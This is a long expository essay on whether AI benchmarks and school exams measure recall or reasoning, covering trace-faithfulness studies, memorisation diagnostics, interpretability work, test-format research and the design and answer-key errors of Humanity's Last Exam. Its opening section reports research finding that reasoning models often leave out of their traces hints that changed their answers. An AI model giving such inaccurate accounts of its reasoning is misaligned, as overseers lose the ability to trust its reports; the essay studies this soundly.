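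Another way to test faithfulness is to plant something that influences the answer and check whether it appears in the trace. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option, and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. In these cases, the hint appeared on average in 25% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces and 39% of DeepSeek-R1's. Both models date from early 2025, and the rates could be quite different for current ones.

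Nwadike and colleagues accept that traces can be unfaithful but think critics have drawn too strong a conclusion. They cite Zaman and Srivastava (2025), who argue that an influence can work through a trace without being mentioned in it. For instance, a hint towards option B might lead the model to look for arguments for B, which might then determine the answer. Measured faithfulness also rises if researchers draw several traces for each question and check whether any of them mentions the hint. This is a fair point about whether traces matter at all, but it helps less with detecting recall, because the examiner wants to know about the very influence that the trace leaves out. A memorised answer is also harder to test for than a hint, because the experimenter didn't put it there and usually can't remove it for comparison.

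Nwadike and colleagues conclude that researchers who use traces as evidence of reasoning should measure and report how faithful those traces are. That seems right, and it would rule out the common practice of reading a few sensible-looking traces and concluding that the model reasoned.

### Labelling the steps in a trace

In *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy*, Zoumpoulidi, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos (2026) studied models in roughly the way Gierl studied pupils. They collected traces from seven reasoning models on 3,138 mathematics problems from GSM8K, GSM-hard (GSM8K with larger numbers) and MATH-500. Llama-3.3-70B then divided each trace into steps and assigned each step a level from the revised Bloom taxonomy. Even a simple problem can produce several kinds of step. In one GSM8K problem, a mechanic's revenue comes to $520 on Thursday and $480 on Friday,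 and the question is how much more the better day brought in. A model reads the problem, calculates each day's revenue, subtracts to get $40, and checks its arithmetic.

Two people independently labelled 1,633 of the steps. They agreed with Llama (kappas of 0.92 and 0.91) slightly more than with each other (0.89). Agreement was much higher than in the studies described earlier, which applied Bloom labels to whole questions, perhaps because a single step usually does only one thing. The kappas measure agreement only on the labels. One of the researchers separately checked how Llama had divided the text by reading 50 samples.

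Applying made up 27% to 44% of steps and was the largest or nearly the largest category for every model. Remembering made up 9% to 13.5% of steps in six of the models and 28% in Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. Most traces began with remembering and understanding, moved on to applying, and ended with more evaluation.

These figures can overstate the share of recall in the models' answers, because Zoumpoulidi and colleagues count restating the question word for word as Remembering, along with recalling a theorem. A model that copies out the problem before starting scores higher on Remembering, even though copying retrieves nothing from training. Phi-4-reasoning's high figure could also partly reflect its default settings, which include a detailed system prompt (standing instructions that come before the question).

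Memorised solutions are a larger problem. A model that recites a worked solution from its training data will produce lines such as "6 × 60 = 360", and a labeller will reasonably call them Applying. This may have happened with MATH-500, one of the sets that Zoumpoulidi and colleagues used, because Wu and colleagues found evidence that an older Qwen model had memorised much of it. The labels describe the kind of thinking that the text expresses, and even very high agreement between labellers can't show that the model did that thinking.

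### Looking for memorisation one token at a time

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, compared reasoning traces from OLMo 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, with its training data, which is public and searchable. At each token, they took the 20 continuations with the highest probability under the model and measured how closely that ranking matched how often each one appears in the training data. A strong correlation suggests that the model is following familiar patterns of text.

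They calculated this in three ways. The local score is based on how often each candidate follows the words just before it. The long-range score is based on how often the candidate appears together with influential words in the question, and the mid-range score does the same for words the model has already written. In one example, OLMo had to count how often the fruit "pitanga" appeared in a list. It wrongly wrote "appearing 5 times", and "appearing 5" is a common phrase in the training data. The local score for the "5" was 0.81, while the other two scores were 0.24 and 0.03. The model may therefore have written the usual continuation without counting.

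The local score was the highest of the three for up to 67% of the wrong tokens examined. One of the three scores will nearly always be highest, even if all of them are low, so this figure is easy to over-interpret. Common continuations are also often correct. For example, "2 + 2 =" is usually followed by "4" in the training data, and a model that really adds will also write "4". The scores are probably more useful for finding suspicious steps in wrong answers than for deciding whether a correct answer came from memory.

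Li and colleagues also made GSM8K problems less familiar by using longer numbers, decimals or base 2, and OLMo's accuracy fell from 82.0% to 25.6%. They attribute such drops to heavy reliance on memory, but base 2 arithmetic is also harder for most people who understand it. A task about capitalising book titles gives clearer evidence of recall. OLMo got 87.5% right when it answered directly and only 26.7% when it worked step by step. Apparently, the model knew how the titles normally look, and spelling out the procedure interfered with recalling them.

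### Grading the argument

An examiner can avoid some of these difficulties by asking for the argument and marking it. Whether the trace is faithful then matters less, because the marks depend on whether the submitted argument is valid. Nwadike and colleagues regard validity as the property that most directly supports a claim about reasoning ability. They prefer mechanical checks where possible, such as recalculating each line of arithmetic, running a proof checker or replaying an agent's tool calls. If only a judge with a marking scheme is available, they want authors to treat the result as weaker evidence.

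Models can score much lower when graders mark the whole argument than when they check only the final answer. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues gave leading models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of the problems' release, and expert graders marked the full proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about a quarter of the marks, and the other models earned less than 5%. Models of that period were already doing well in competitions that ask only for a final number, so correct numbers were a poor guide to whether a model could write a sound proof.

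Those scores are now of historical interest. AFP reported in July 2026 that systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu had scored 100% on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, which also requires proofs. AI systems have since gone well beyond competition problems. In November 2026 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that human experts had gone through and understood an AI-found proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing theory. The proof checker Lean has also certified the proof.

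A valid proof doesn't show whether the model worked it out or remembered it. A model could recite a textbook proof from memory and rightly get full marks. But it can't have memorised a new proof of an open problem, because no complete version existed. Some of the steps may be familiar, but someone or something had to work out how to combine them. New theorems are therefore much better evidence of reasoning than correct answers to old questions, though they don't help much in interpreting a GSM8K score.

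### Switching off parts of a model

Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can look for recall and reasoning there. In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025), Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 30 recall questions and 30 reasoning questions. They recorded which components were more active on each kind, then disabled those components and retested the model.

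| What they disabled | Change on recall questions | Change on reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| Components linked to recall | −15% | −2% |
| Components linked to reasoning | −3% | −14% |
| Random components, same number | −2% | −2% |

Neuroscientists call this pattern a double dissociation. If damage to one area harms only speech and damage to another harms only vision, the two abilities probably depend on partly different machinery. The random ablations also rule out general damage to the model as the only cause of the losses.

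With 30 questions of each kind, though, a 15% loss is only four or five questions. Fartale and colleagues are also inconsistent about where the components sit. They write that early layers mainly support recall and later ones support reasoning, but their cross-validated list puts layers 1, 2 and 18 under reasoning and layers as late as 17, 19 and 25 under recall. Their abstract mentions three families of models, but they describe experiments on only one and leave the others for future work.

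The questions themselves raise a bigger doubt. One recall question is "What is the capital of France?" In its reasoning counterpart, the model is given the facts that Paris is the French capital and that France is in Europe, and has to name the continent Paris is in. Fartale and colleagues say that they balanced the questions for length, but the first of these has 6 words and the second has 17. The second is also easy to answer from memory, since most models can recall that Paris is in Europe. For other reasoning questions, the model has to work out the grammar of a little-known language such as Chickasaw from translated sentences. These clearly require reasoning, but they are very different from questions about capitals.

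A double dissociation could therefore appear without any general division between recall and reasoning. Disabling components that handle country names would harm answers about capitals but not answers about Chickasaw grammar. Two sets of pure recall questions, such as capitals and chemical symbols, could probably produce a similar pattern. Running that comparison would show how much of the result is specific to recall and reasoning.

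### A single direction for reasoning?

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, make a stronger claim. At each layer, a model represents a piece of text as a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with many dimensions. Hong and colleagues averaged these points over reasoning questions and over memory questions, then subtracted one average from the other:

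r = mean(reasoning questions) − mean(memory questions)

The result, r, is a direction in the space. A question's position along it gives a single score, from more memory-like to more reasoning-like.

The reasoning group contained GSM8K and its multilingual version, and the memory group contained Chinese humanities questions and PopQA, a set of factual questions. GPT-4o divided a fifth set, MMLU-Pro, by rating each question from 0 (memory) to 1 (reasoning). In four small models (7 to 9 billion parameters), the two groups separated clearly along the direction. On MMLU-Pro, a question's position along the direction correlated strongly with GPT-4o's rating, at 0.84 for LLaMA3-8B and 0.75 for Mistral-7B. Coding problems, which plausibly need both memory and reasoning, fell near the boundary.

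Hong and colleagues then added a multiple of r to the models' internal states as the models answered, shifting those states towards the reasoning side on reasoning questions and the memory side on memory questions. Gemma2-9B's accuracy on the reasoning part of MMLU-Pro rose from 29.2% to 44.7%. Many gains were much smaller. Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 35.1% to 36.2% on GSM8K and didn't improve on the multilingual version.

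One case shows how a push towards memory might help. LLaMA3-8B had to say how fast a sound wave travels if its frequency is four times that of a wave with speed v. It reasoned its way to the wrong answer, v/4. After the push, it stated that the speed of sound doesn't depend on frequency and answered v. The question was one of 184 that the model had answered wrongly and on which its internal position disagreed with GPT-4o's rating. Correcting the position raised accuracy on these questions from 0% to 21%. However, because every answer was wrong to begin with, no disturbance could have lowered accuracy.

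### Could length, wording or task type explain it?

GSM8K questions are short stories with numbers, and PopQA questions ask for facts about named people and things, so a direction that separates the two sets might be detecting numbers, length or subject matter. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) tested some of these explanations on a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B. In a first comparison of MATH-500 with PopQA, length alone sorted about 96.5% of the questions correctly. Nabi then assembled 200 reasoning questions from MATH-500 and GSM8K and 200 factual ones from PopQA and TriviaQA, and matched the two groups for length.

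| Information used to sort the matched questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Length only | 64.8% |
| Vocabulary only | 96.0% |
| One internal direction | 99.8% |
| All 1,024 internal dimensions | 99.8% |
| All internal dimensions, trained on random labels | 48.8% |

A single direction therefore works as well as the model's entire internal state, which supports part of Hong and colleagues' claim. But a program that uses only which words appear gets 96% right. Length explains little after matching, while vocabulary could account for nearly all of the separation. The remaining four percentage points may reflect reasoning, or features of wording that a vocabulary count misses, such as word order. Nabi interprets the direction as separating these groups of tasks and does not claim that it represents reasoning in general.

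Hong and colleagues have some answers to this objection. The same direction works for Chinese and English questions and for different answer formats, so it can't depend on a few English words. The division within MMLU-Pro is also a fairer test than comparing GSM8K with PopQA, since all the questions come from one benchmark. However, GPT-4o made that division by reading the questions. If it relied on their wording and subject to decide which ones need reasoning, the smaller models could have picked up the same cues.

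Hong and colleagues' best evidence comes from GSM-Symbolic, which takes 100 GSM8K questions as templates and changes details such as the numbers, while keeping length, wording and task type nearly the same. When they pushed the models away from the reasoning side, accuracy fell more on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K, and a mild push even slightly improved GSM8K scores. They suggest that the models had seen GSM8K in training and were partly answering it from memory, which would explain the pattern in a way that vocabulary would not. Another possible explanation is that the changed numbers make the problems a bit harder, so any interference lowers accuracy more.

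Both Hong and colleagues and Nabi measured the direction at the end of the question, before the model began its answer. A signal at that point can show what kind of question the model has registered but not, by itself, what the model went on to do. A model that has memorised a GSM8K problem may still represent it as a reasoning problem. The separation is therefore closer to a Bloom label produced inside the model than to a record of the model's response process.

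The direction also changes when the model changes. Nabi compared Qwen3-0.6B with a version trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics. A newly fitted direction still sorted 99.5% of the questions correctly, but its average similarity to the old one was only 0.45, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Anyone using such a direction to detect recall would have to refit it for each version of a model.

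A better test would keep the question the same and vary only whether the model has seen the answer. Singh's paired models, each trained on the answers to a different half of the same tasks, come close to this. If an internal signal differed between the two models on the same question, the question's length, wording or task type could not explain the difference. But a model could not have derived Singh's answers, so the experiment would need new questions that a model can either work out or remember.

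## In exams for people, do questions with one checkable answer end up testing recall?

Critics of multiple-choice exams often conflate two claims. One is that a question with a fixed answer can't require reasoning. The other is that it can, but that people who have to write exams quickly and cheaply mostly use such questions to test recall. Better question writers or a bigger budget might help, but only if the first claim is false.

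Most research on school exams compares multiple choice with "constructed response", which means any question where examinees produce their own answer. Randy Bennett, who has written widely on test formats, says these questions range from slight modifications of multiple choice to complex performances. Carbon-14 question (b), which asks for a number of grams, would count as constructed response even though a line of code can mark it. So when a school study finds that constructed-response questions are more demanding, the reason may be the essays and long solutions among them. Such a finding doesn't show that removing the options from a multiple-choice question would make it more demanding.

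### Fixed options can require reasoning

The first claim is fairly easy to reject. Bloom and colleagues' handbook already included multiple-choice questions at its highest level, and Loyola Marymount University gives its teachers methods for writing them. One is to describe several versions of a machine and ask which would do a particular job best. A student who has never seen the machines has to work out what each feature does.

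Wang and Schueler (2026), in *The Challenge of Capturing Higher-Order Thinking Skills at Scale*, classified 3,570 questions from Massachusetts's state English tests between 2001 and 2023. They used Webb's four levels and called a question "higher-order" if it reached level 3 or 4. Asking for a word's part of speech was level 1, and asking why an author used a certain literary device was level 3. Two people rating the same question agreed 95.5% of the time on whether it was higher-order (a kappa of roughly 0.85).

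About 19% of the questions were higher-order, and 53% of those were multiple choice. This suggests that multiple-choice questions can be demanding.

The same figures do support the second claim. Only about one in nine multiple-choice questions was higher-order, while every open-response question was. Some of this difference may come from the rating scheme. Webb's level 3 includes justification, and the raters put one question at that level because pupils had to support a description with evidence from the text. Pupils can do this directly in an open response, but in a multiple-choice question they can at most pick the strongest piece of evidence.

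Open-ended questions aren't always demanding either. Wang and Schueler cite analyses of other tests in which the share of open-ended questions that called for higher-order thinking ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the state and grade. Michael Martinez similarly concluded in a 1999 review, *Cognition and the Question of Test Item Format*, that multiple-choice questions can call for complex thinking but often don't, and that constructed-response questions cover a wider range of demands.

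### Frederiksen's argument about cost

The best-known version of the second claim comes from Norman Frederiksen of Educational Testing Service, a large American test maker. The bias in the title of *The Real Test Bias* (Frederiksen, 1981) is against teaching whatever the tests leave out, not against particular groups of pupils.

Frederiksen argued that schools are under pressure to raise test scores because governments use them to hold schools accountable. On this account, the tests are usually multiple choice because that format is cheaper, and it has "virtually driven out" tests that require constructed responses. Teachers then concentrate on what the tests measure. Frederiksen thought this favoured crystallised intelligence (roughly, the use of what one has already learned) over fluid intelligence (the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems), and made the same argument in a 1984 article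 of the same name in *American Psychologist*.

Frederiksen reported that format makes little difference in tests of basic skills but matters for complex problem-solving. A test of multiplication tables could therefore be multiple choice without much loss. The harm comes when a school system, to save money, also uses multiple choice for problems that need another format. Frederiksen also suggested justifying the expense of other formats by using them in lessons, where they would give pupils practice and feedback as well as a score.

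Cost was still a pressure decades later. Under the No Child Left Behind Act, the US law that tied federal school funding to annual testing, states relied heavily on multiple choice. Education Week (2010) reported a backlash from critics who accepted that such tests were cheap and reliable but thought they missed complex skills. Some states were then considering shared tests with more open-ended questions. Scott Marion, a consultant advising several of them, told the newspaper that "it does cost more to base a system on open-ended items", especially if the state needs scores back quickly.

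The states' next steps fit Frederiksen's account quite well. Herman, La Torre Matrundola and Wang (2015), in *On the road to assessing deeper learning*, studied the plans for two new tests that groups of states had developed together. Only 10–20% of the questions and tasks appeared to be highly demanding, though they carried about 30–45% of the marks. Most of that demand was in the performance tasks, which are longer pieces of work, and the end-of-year exams remained relatively undemanding. Massachusetts used one of the two tests, PARCC, for only two years. Wang and Schueler attribute the end of several such programmes to cost, politics and measurement problems.

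But scoring costs can't be the whole explanation. *Creating Better Classroom Tests* (Gulliksen, 1985) found that the tests teachers write for their own classes had not improved in the previous 40 years, and had perhaps got worse. A teacher with 30 pupils doesn't face a state's marking bill. Writing good questions also takes skill and time, which teachers may lack. Gulliksen thought many other kinds of objectively marked question were better than multiple choice, and did not recommend essays as the only remedy.

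### How demanding were the state tests?

The Hewlett Foundation, which wanted American schools to teach more critical thinking and problem-solving, funded a study by the research institute RAND of whether state tests measured these skills. In that study, *Estimating the Percentage of Students Who Were Tested on Cognitively Demanding Items*, Yuan and Le (2012) rated test questions by Webb's levels. They concentrated on states whose tests had a reputation for being demanding, so the average state test was probably less demanding than the ones they rated.

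Their ratings for 14 states appear in the Fordham Institute's *Evaluating the Content and Quality of Next Generation Assessments*, a 2016 comparison of newer tests:

| Share of questions in 14 states | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 41.2% | 51.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Reading | 31.5% | 43.8% | 23.3% | 1.6% |

Another summary, in NORC's *Development and Implementation of a STEM K-12 Indicator on State Assessment Policies*, gives a lower figure. It reports that Yuan and Le looked at 17 states and found that fewer than 2% of mathematics questions were highly demanding. The two summaries may cover different sets of tests or define "highly demanding" differently, but in both, such mathematics questions were rare.

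Many of the remaining questions required more than recall. About half of the mathematics questions were at level 2, which includes multi-step problems, and even level 1 includes one-step calculations. So at least 59% of the mathematics questions in these states required more than recall or a single routine step. On Massachusetts English tests, only 21% of questions were at level 1 in 2001, when critics were already complaining about multiple choice, and 5% were in 2023.

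These figures suggest that cheap exams for schoolchildren mostly test routine skills and seldom require pupils to plan an approach or defend a conclusion. That is a real gap, but it is a more modest complaint than saying the exams test memory.

The Fordham Institute's comparison also makes it possible to check whether tests with more multiple choice are less demanding. Its reviewers rated four programmes' mathematics tests for grades 5 and 8:

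| Test | Share of questions that are traditional multiple choice | Marks at level 3 or 4, grade 5 | Marks at level 3 or 4, grade 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT Aspire | 75% or more | 36.8% | 35.0% |
| MCAS (Massachusetts) | 75% or more | 2.0% | 14.0% |
| PARCC | Under 50% | 11.1% | 24.7% |
| Smarter Balanced | Under 50% | 17.8% | 9.4% |

The four tests show no clear relationship between how much they relied on multiple choice and how demanding they were. Of the two that relied on it most, one was the most demanding and the other was the least demanding at grade 5. With only four tests, we could easily miss a weak relationship. ACT Aspire also has a few extended tasks that carry a lot of marks, which could account for much of its high figure. But ACT Aspire and MCAS differed by nearly 35 percentage points at grade 5 despite having a similar share of multiple-choice questions, so something else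 must matter a great deal.

How much a test relies on recall may depend on what the state asks its question writers to produce. When Massachusetts moved to tests aligned with the Common Core, a set of more demanding standards that many states shared, higher-order questions rose from 17% to 28% of the English questions and from 35% to 53% of the marks. Wang and Schueler trace the change to a fall in level 1 questions. The instructions to question writers had changed between the two periods, while the multiple-choice format had stayed the same.

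### Do the two formats measure the same ability?

Other studies give the same people both multiple-choice and written-answer questions and compare their scores. If multiple choice tested recall and written answers tested reasoning, some people should do well on one and badly on the other.

The results depend on how the questions are matched. A researcher can print carbon-14 question (b) once with four options and once with a blank space, so that both versions share a stem (the text before the options). Or the researcher can compare multiple-choice questions about half-lives with an essay on how archaeologists date a site, which changes the content and the task as well as the format.

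Michael Rodriguez combined studies of both kinds in a 2003 synthesis, *Construct Equivalence of Multiple-Choice and Constructed-Response Items*. After correcting for measurement error, Rodriguez found that scores on the two formats correlated almost perfectly when the questions shared a stem. The correlation was lower when they didn't, particularly when the written questions were essays. This is what one would expect if the choice of question matters more than whether it comes with options. However, shared-stem studies can only use questions that work in both formats, which rules out tasks like setting a poem to music. The near-perfect correlation is therefore weak evidence about the questions that exam authors leave out because they are hard to mark.

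Bennett, Rock and Wang (1990), in *Free-Response and Multiple-Choice Items*, analysed the Advanced Placement exam in computer science, which American pupils take for university credit. A statistical model with one underlying ability fitted the results better than a model with separate abilities for multiple-choice and free-response questions, although the free-response questions might have been expected to measure a different ability. In tests of reading and mathematics for grades 3 to 8, *An Investigation of Item Type in a Standards-Based Assessment* (2007) raised doubts about whether open-ended questions are worth including, because they cost more to score and pupils are more likely to leave them blank.

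Those doubts are reasonable if the aim is to rank pupils, but a high correlation doesn't show that people think the same way on both kinds of question. Suppose half of a chemistry class has studied hard and half has not. The first group can recall the half-life of carbon-14 and do the three halvings, and the second group can do neither. Scores on (a) and (b) would then correlate perfectly, even though the two questions require different thinking. The correlation would disappear if the teacher had drilled some pupils on facts and others on methods. A correlation describes how abilities go together in a particular group, and Bloom and colleagues had already found that how they go together depends on the curriculum.

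Wang and Schueler estimated the correlation between pupils' ability on higher-order and lower-order questions, after removing measurement error. For the newer Massachusetts tests, it averaged 0.97 and was sometimes 1. Raters had sorted the questions by the kind of thinking they seemed to require, but pupils' scores on these tests hardly distinguished the two groups. For the older tests, the correlation averaged 0.86, and the lowest was 0.66.

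The two kinds of score were not completely interchangeable, at least among tenth-graders. A pupil who scored one standard deviation higher on the higher-order questions tended to attend a school where 1.26 percentage points more pupils went on to college, after allowing for the lower-order score. The corresponding figure for lower-order questions was 5.36 points. So the higher-order questions added some information, though less than the lower-order ones. (The college figures were for whole schools, because the data didn't follow individual pupils.)

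O'Neil and Brown (1997) studied pupils' thinking more directly in *Differential Effects of Question Formats in Math Assessment on Metacognition and Affect*. They gave 1,032 eighth-graders multiple-choice and open-ended mathematics questions and asked how they had approached each format. Pupils used more strategies on the open-ended questions but checked their work less. Perhaps multiple-choice options prompt checking, since a pupil who calculates 15 g and sees only 5, 10, 20 and 40 g knows they have made a mistake.

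Options also allow a pupil to work backwards. On question (b), one could take each option in turn and double it three times until one of them reaches 80 g. This is still a derivation, but of a different kind from halving 80. The Fordham Institute's reviewers found many mathematics questions that pupils could solve by more than one strategy. They pointed out that this can be a problem in multiple choice if the question was supposed to test a specific method. An exact-match question has the same weakness unless the marker also sees the working. (How options affect AI models is a separate matter, and experiments that remove them give more direct evidence.)

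### Case questions in medicine

Medical exams are a useful test of whether authors can get past recall while keeping a fixed answer. Medicine involves a huge number of facts, and examiners often embed them in a short description of a patient. Compare two questions:

- Which gland fails in Addison's disease?
- A patient has had months of tiredness and weight loss, with darkening skin, low blood pressure, low sodium and high potassium. Which gland is failing?

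The answer to both questions is the adrenal gland, and both could have the same four options. The first requires recalling a fact. For the second, a student might reason that a lack of the hormone aldosterone would lower sodium and raise potassium, and that the adrenal glands make aldosterone.

In *Do Short Cases Elicit Different Thinking Processes Than Factual Knowledge Questions Do?* (2001), Schuwirth and colleagues had medical students and general practitioners think aloud as they answered both types of question. They concluded that the cases drew out thinking closer to real problem-solving. This supports using cases, and it shows that a question writer can change the thinking a question requires without changing how it is marked.

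A clinical case doesn't make every examinee reason, though. A specialist who has treated dozens of patients with Addison's disease may recognise it from the darkened skin and high potassium before thinking about hormones. For that specialist the question is close to recall, so the label "higher-order" applies only to people with less experience.

A case can also end up testing only recall if it includes a giveaway. Adding "the patient was diagnosed with Addison's disease last year" would turn the second question back into the first without changing the answer key.

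### How much depends on the subject

In the 14 states, about 25% of reading questions were at level 3 or above, compared with 8% of mathematics questions. The tests came from the same states and the same period of cost pressure, so the subject seems to make a difference. Some of the gap may reflect the rating scheme. Reviewers for the Fordham Institute complained that in mathematics the lower levels seemed to depend on the number of steps and the upper levels on the depth of reasoning. A long calculation could then stay at level 2 while a question about the theme of a passage reached level 3.

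Labels can vary even more within a subject. The TIMSS mathematics tests assign 20–25% of their questions to the "reasoning" domain, but Yuan and Le's later ratings put under 2% of them at Webb's level 3 or above. Comparing the share of reasoning questions in two exams therefore requires figures based on the same scheme.

Recall is also unusually easy to avoid in tests of reading and school mathematics. A reading test includes the passage, and school mathematics relies on a fairly small number of rules that pupils can apply to endless new problems. In history, anatomy or law, a question writer can produce hundreds of acceptable questions by going through a textbook and asking for one fact after another. The temptation that Frederiksen described should be greater in those subjects, and we can't tell from the Massachusetts and RAND figures how many question writers resist it.

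## Are AI benchmarks with checkable answers mostly tests of recall?

The makers of AI benchmarks probably face less cost pressure than a state education department, because they need only a few thousand questions and can reuse them on every new model. But a benchmark stops being useful once most models get nearly everything right, so they look for questions that current models fail. One easy way to write such a question is to ask for an obscure fact.

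Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a good case to study because its makers published detailed rules. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* says the benchmark is meant to test both depth of reasoning, with world-class mathematics as the example, and breadth of knowledge.

### How the rules shaped Humanity's Last Exam

According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, nearly 1,000 people contributed questions, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. They competed for $500,000 in prizes ($5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500). They made more than 70,000 attempts to write a question that a group of language models couldn't answer correctly, and about 13,000 succeeded. Human reviewers narrowed these to 6,000 candidates, which supplied the 2,500 public questions and a private set.

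Each question in *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE; Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) needed one short answer that specialists would accept. Many facts already fit that form. One HLE question asks how many paired tendons a small oval bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. The answer is a number, and there is no obvious way to work it out without dissecting a hummingbird. But a long calculation also ends in a number, so a question that requires one fits the rule just as easily. The rule excludes reasoning whose whole value lies in the argument. The paper told reviewers to give a score of zero to questions that asked for a proof, so mathematicians who wanted to contribute had to ask "how many" or "which" instead of "prove that".

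Questions also had to resist a quick search, which rules out well-known facts but not rare ones. Phan and colleagues told reviewers to give searchable questions zero as well, but to accept trivia and questions whose answers appear in a paper or a book. The rules for contributors listed precise historical details and local customs as suitable topics. Contributors writing factual questions therefore had a reason to use specialist monographs instead of encyclopaedias. A contributor could also meet the search requirement without any obscure knowledge by inventing a new calculation, since no website would contain the result.

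After the release, HLE's makers looked for questions that a model answered correctly with a search tool and incorrectly without one. They checked these by hand and removed the ones that were easy to look up. According to Scale Labs, they replaced some of them with questions from a backup pool. This should have removed more recall questions than calculations, because a search engine can supply a missing fact more easily than a new derivation. It probably moved HLE slightly towards reasoning, but the effect can't have been large, because the leading models scored about the same before and after.

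HLE prohibited open-ended questions and any that depend on subjective interpretation. This excluded most of what Bloom's revised taxonomy calls Create and Webb's scheme calls extended thinking, such as designing a study. The rule still allowed questions that test recall or calculation. HLE did disfavor one kind of calculation, by instructing reviewers to mark down questions that needed large computations. That would discourage pages of arithmetic but not a short problem that needs an unusual idea.

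Under the most distinctive rule, contributors had to test each question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and on two more OpenAI models if it had no image. Every model had to get an exact-match question wrong, but one could get a multiple-choice question right, in case it had guessed. Models of that generation were weak both on rare facts and on long chains of steps. A classicist could stump them by choosing a less famous inscription, and a mathematician by adding a condition to a problem. The filter therefore made questions harder in whatever way came most naturally to the person writing them.

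*A Human-Centered Critique of the Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark* asks whether the prizes encouraged obscure or convoluted questions that were hard just for the sake of it. The worry is reasonable, but the critique offers no evidence that this happened, and the organisers gave the prizes to the questions they judged best.

Passing this filter shows only that a question was hard for models from 2024. GPT-5 later scored 25.3% on HLE, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools.

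### A psalm and a sphere

Two examples show how different the surviving HLE questions can be. One gives the Hebrew text of Psalm 104:7 and asks for all the closed syllables, those ending in a consonant sound. The answer must follow the Tiberian tradition, a medieval system for pronouncing the Hebrew Bible, as Geoffrey Khan and other scholars have recently reconstructed it. One difficulty is the shewa, a sign that can be silent or pronounced as a short vowel.

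Someone who knows the rules can go through the verse syllable by syllable, so a labeller using Bloom's taxonomy would probably choose Apply. But most people who fail will fail because they don't know the rules, which they can't derive from the verse. Like carbon-14 question (c), which requires a half-life and a calculation, this question requires both knowledge and a procedure, but here the knowledge is far rarer and the procedure is fairly routine.

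The *Human-Centered Critique* quotes the other question, which is about geometry. A package is shaped like a quarter-sphere with a diameter of 250 cm, and spheres come in sizes 0.01 cm apart. What is the diameter of the largest sphere that fits?

The quarter-sphere has a radius of 125 cm and two flat faces that meet at a right angle. The largest sphere, with radius r, touches both flat faces, so its centre is a distance r from each of them. By Pythagoras, this puts its centre r√2 away from the centre of the original ball. The sphere also touches the curved surface, which gives

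r√2 + r = 125, so r = 125 / (1 + √2) ≈ 51.777 cm.

The diameter is about 103.553 cm, and the largest available size is 103.55 cm. An examinee needs no knowledge beyond school geometry. Someone who gets the question wrong has probably misjudged the shape or made a small mistake.

Both questions have short, definite answers, and the same models failed to answer either correctly. HLE's multiple-choice questions vary in a similar way. One defines a random process on a graph, which is a set of points with lines joining some of them. Two counters start on joined points. At each step one counter, picked at random, jumps to a random neighbour of the other. The examinee must choose the class of graphs on which every arrangement becomes equally likely in the long run.

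If the graph is in separate pieces, the counters cannot leave the piece they started in. If the points fall into two groups with lines only between the groups, each counter stays in its own group. The graph must therefore be connected and not split into two groups this way, and one of the five options describes exactly that class. The question contains everything needed to answer it except some standard ideas about random processes.

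The subjects of HLE's questions give only a rough idea of its mix of recall and reasoning. Mathematics makes up 41% of the questions, biology and medicine 11%, computer science 10%, and physics 9%. The rest covers chemistry, engineering, the humanities and other fields. But a mathematics question can depend mainly on knowing an obscure definition, and a chemistry question can be mostly calculation. The *Human-Centered Critique* suggests using each question's author-supplied solution to score it for the skills it needs, such as recall, deduction or spatial reasoning. These scores would be much more informative than subject labels, but they rely on the solutions being sound, and many are not.

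### Wrong answer keys

Keeping only the questions that models get wrong can turn a small error rate among submissions into a large one among the questions that remain. If the contributor's answer is mistaken, a model that solves the question correctly will be marked wrong, and the question will be kept. Suppose, for illustration, that contributors had the wrong answer in 3% of their 70,000 attempts, or 2,100 cases. Nearly all of these would pass the filter, and they would make up about 16% of the 13,000 questions kept.

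Human reviewers could have caught many of these errors, but Phan and colleagues didn't expect them to fully check solutions that would take more than five minutes to verify. HLE's makers later had students from leading American universities solve samples of the questions, and used the results to remove or revise other questions. After two rounds, they estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public answers.

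FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science, found a higher figure in the subjects it knew best, chemistry and biology. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, describes how its researchers used a literature-searching agent and independent specialists to check 321 text-only questions. Published research directly contradicted around 30% of the answers and supported around 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* gives a more exact figure for the contradicted answers.

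One question that FutureHouse criticised was which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in a particular year. The answer depends on what counts as a noble gas and whether to include a few atoms made in a laboratory, even though the question looks like simple recall.

HLE's makers replied that a review of a biology, chemistry and health subset found a disagreement rate of about 18%, or 25% if a single dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. In several cases, they wrote, only one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that settled the matter. Some questions came from contributors' own experiments, which outsiders could not easily check. This is a fair defence of the answers, but it also suggests that many of these questions depend on very specialised knowledge, because reviewers would not need to have read a particular paper if they could derive the answer from shared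 principles.

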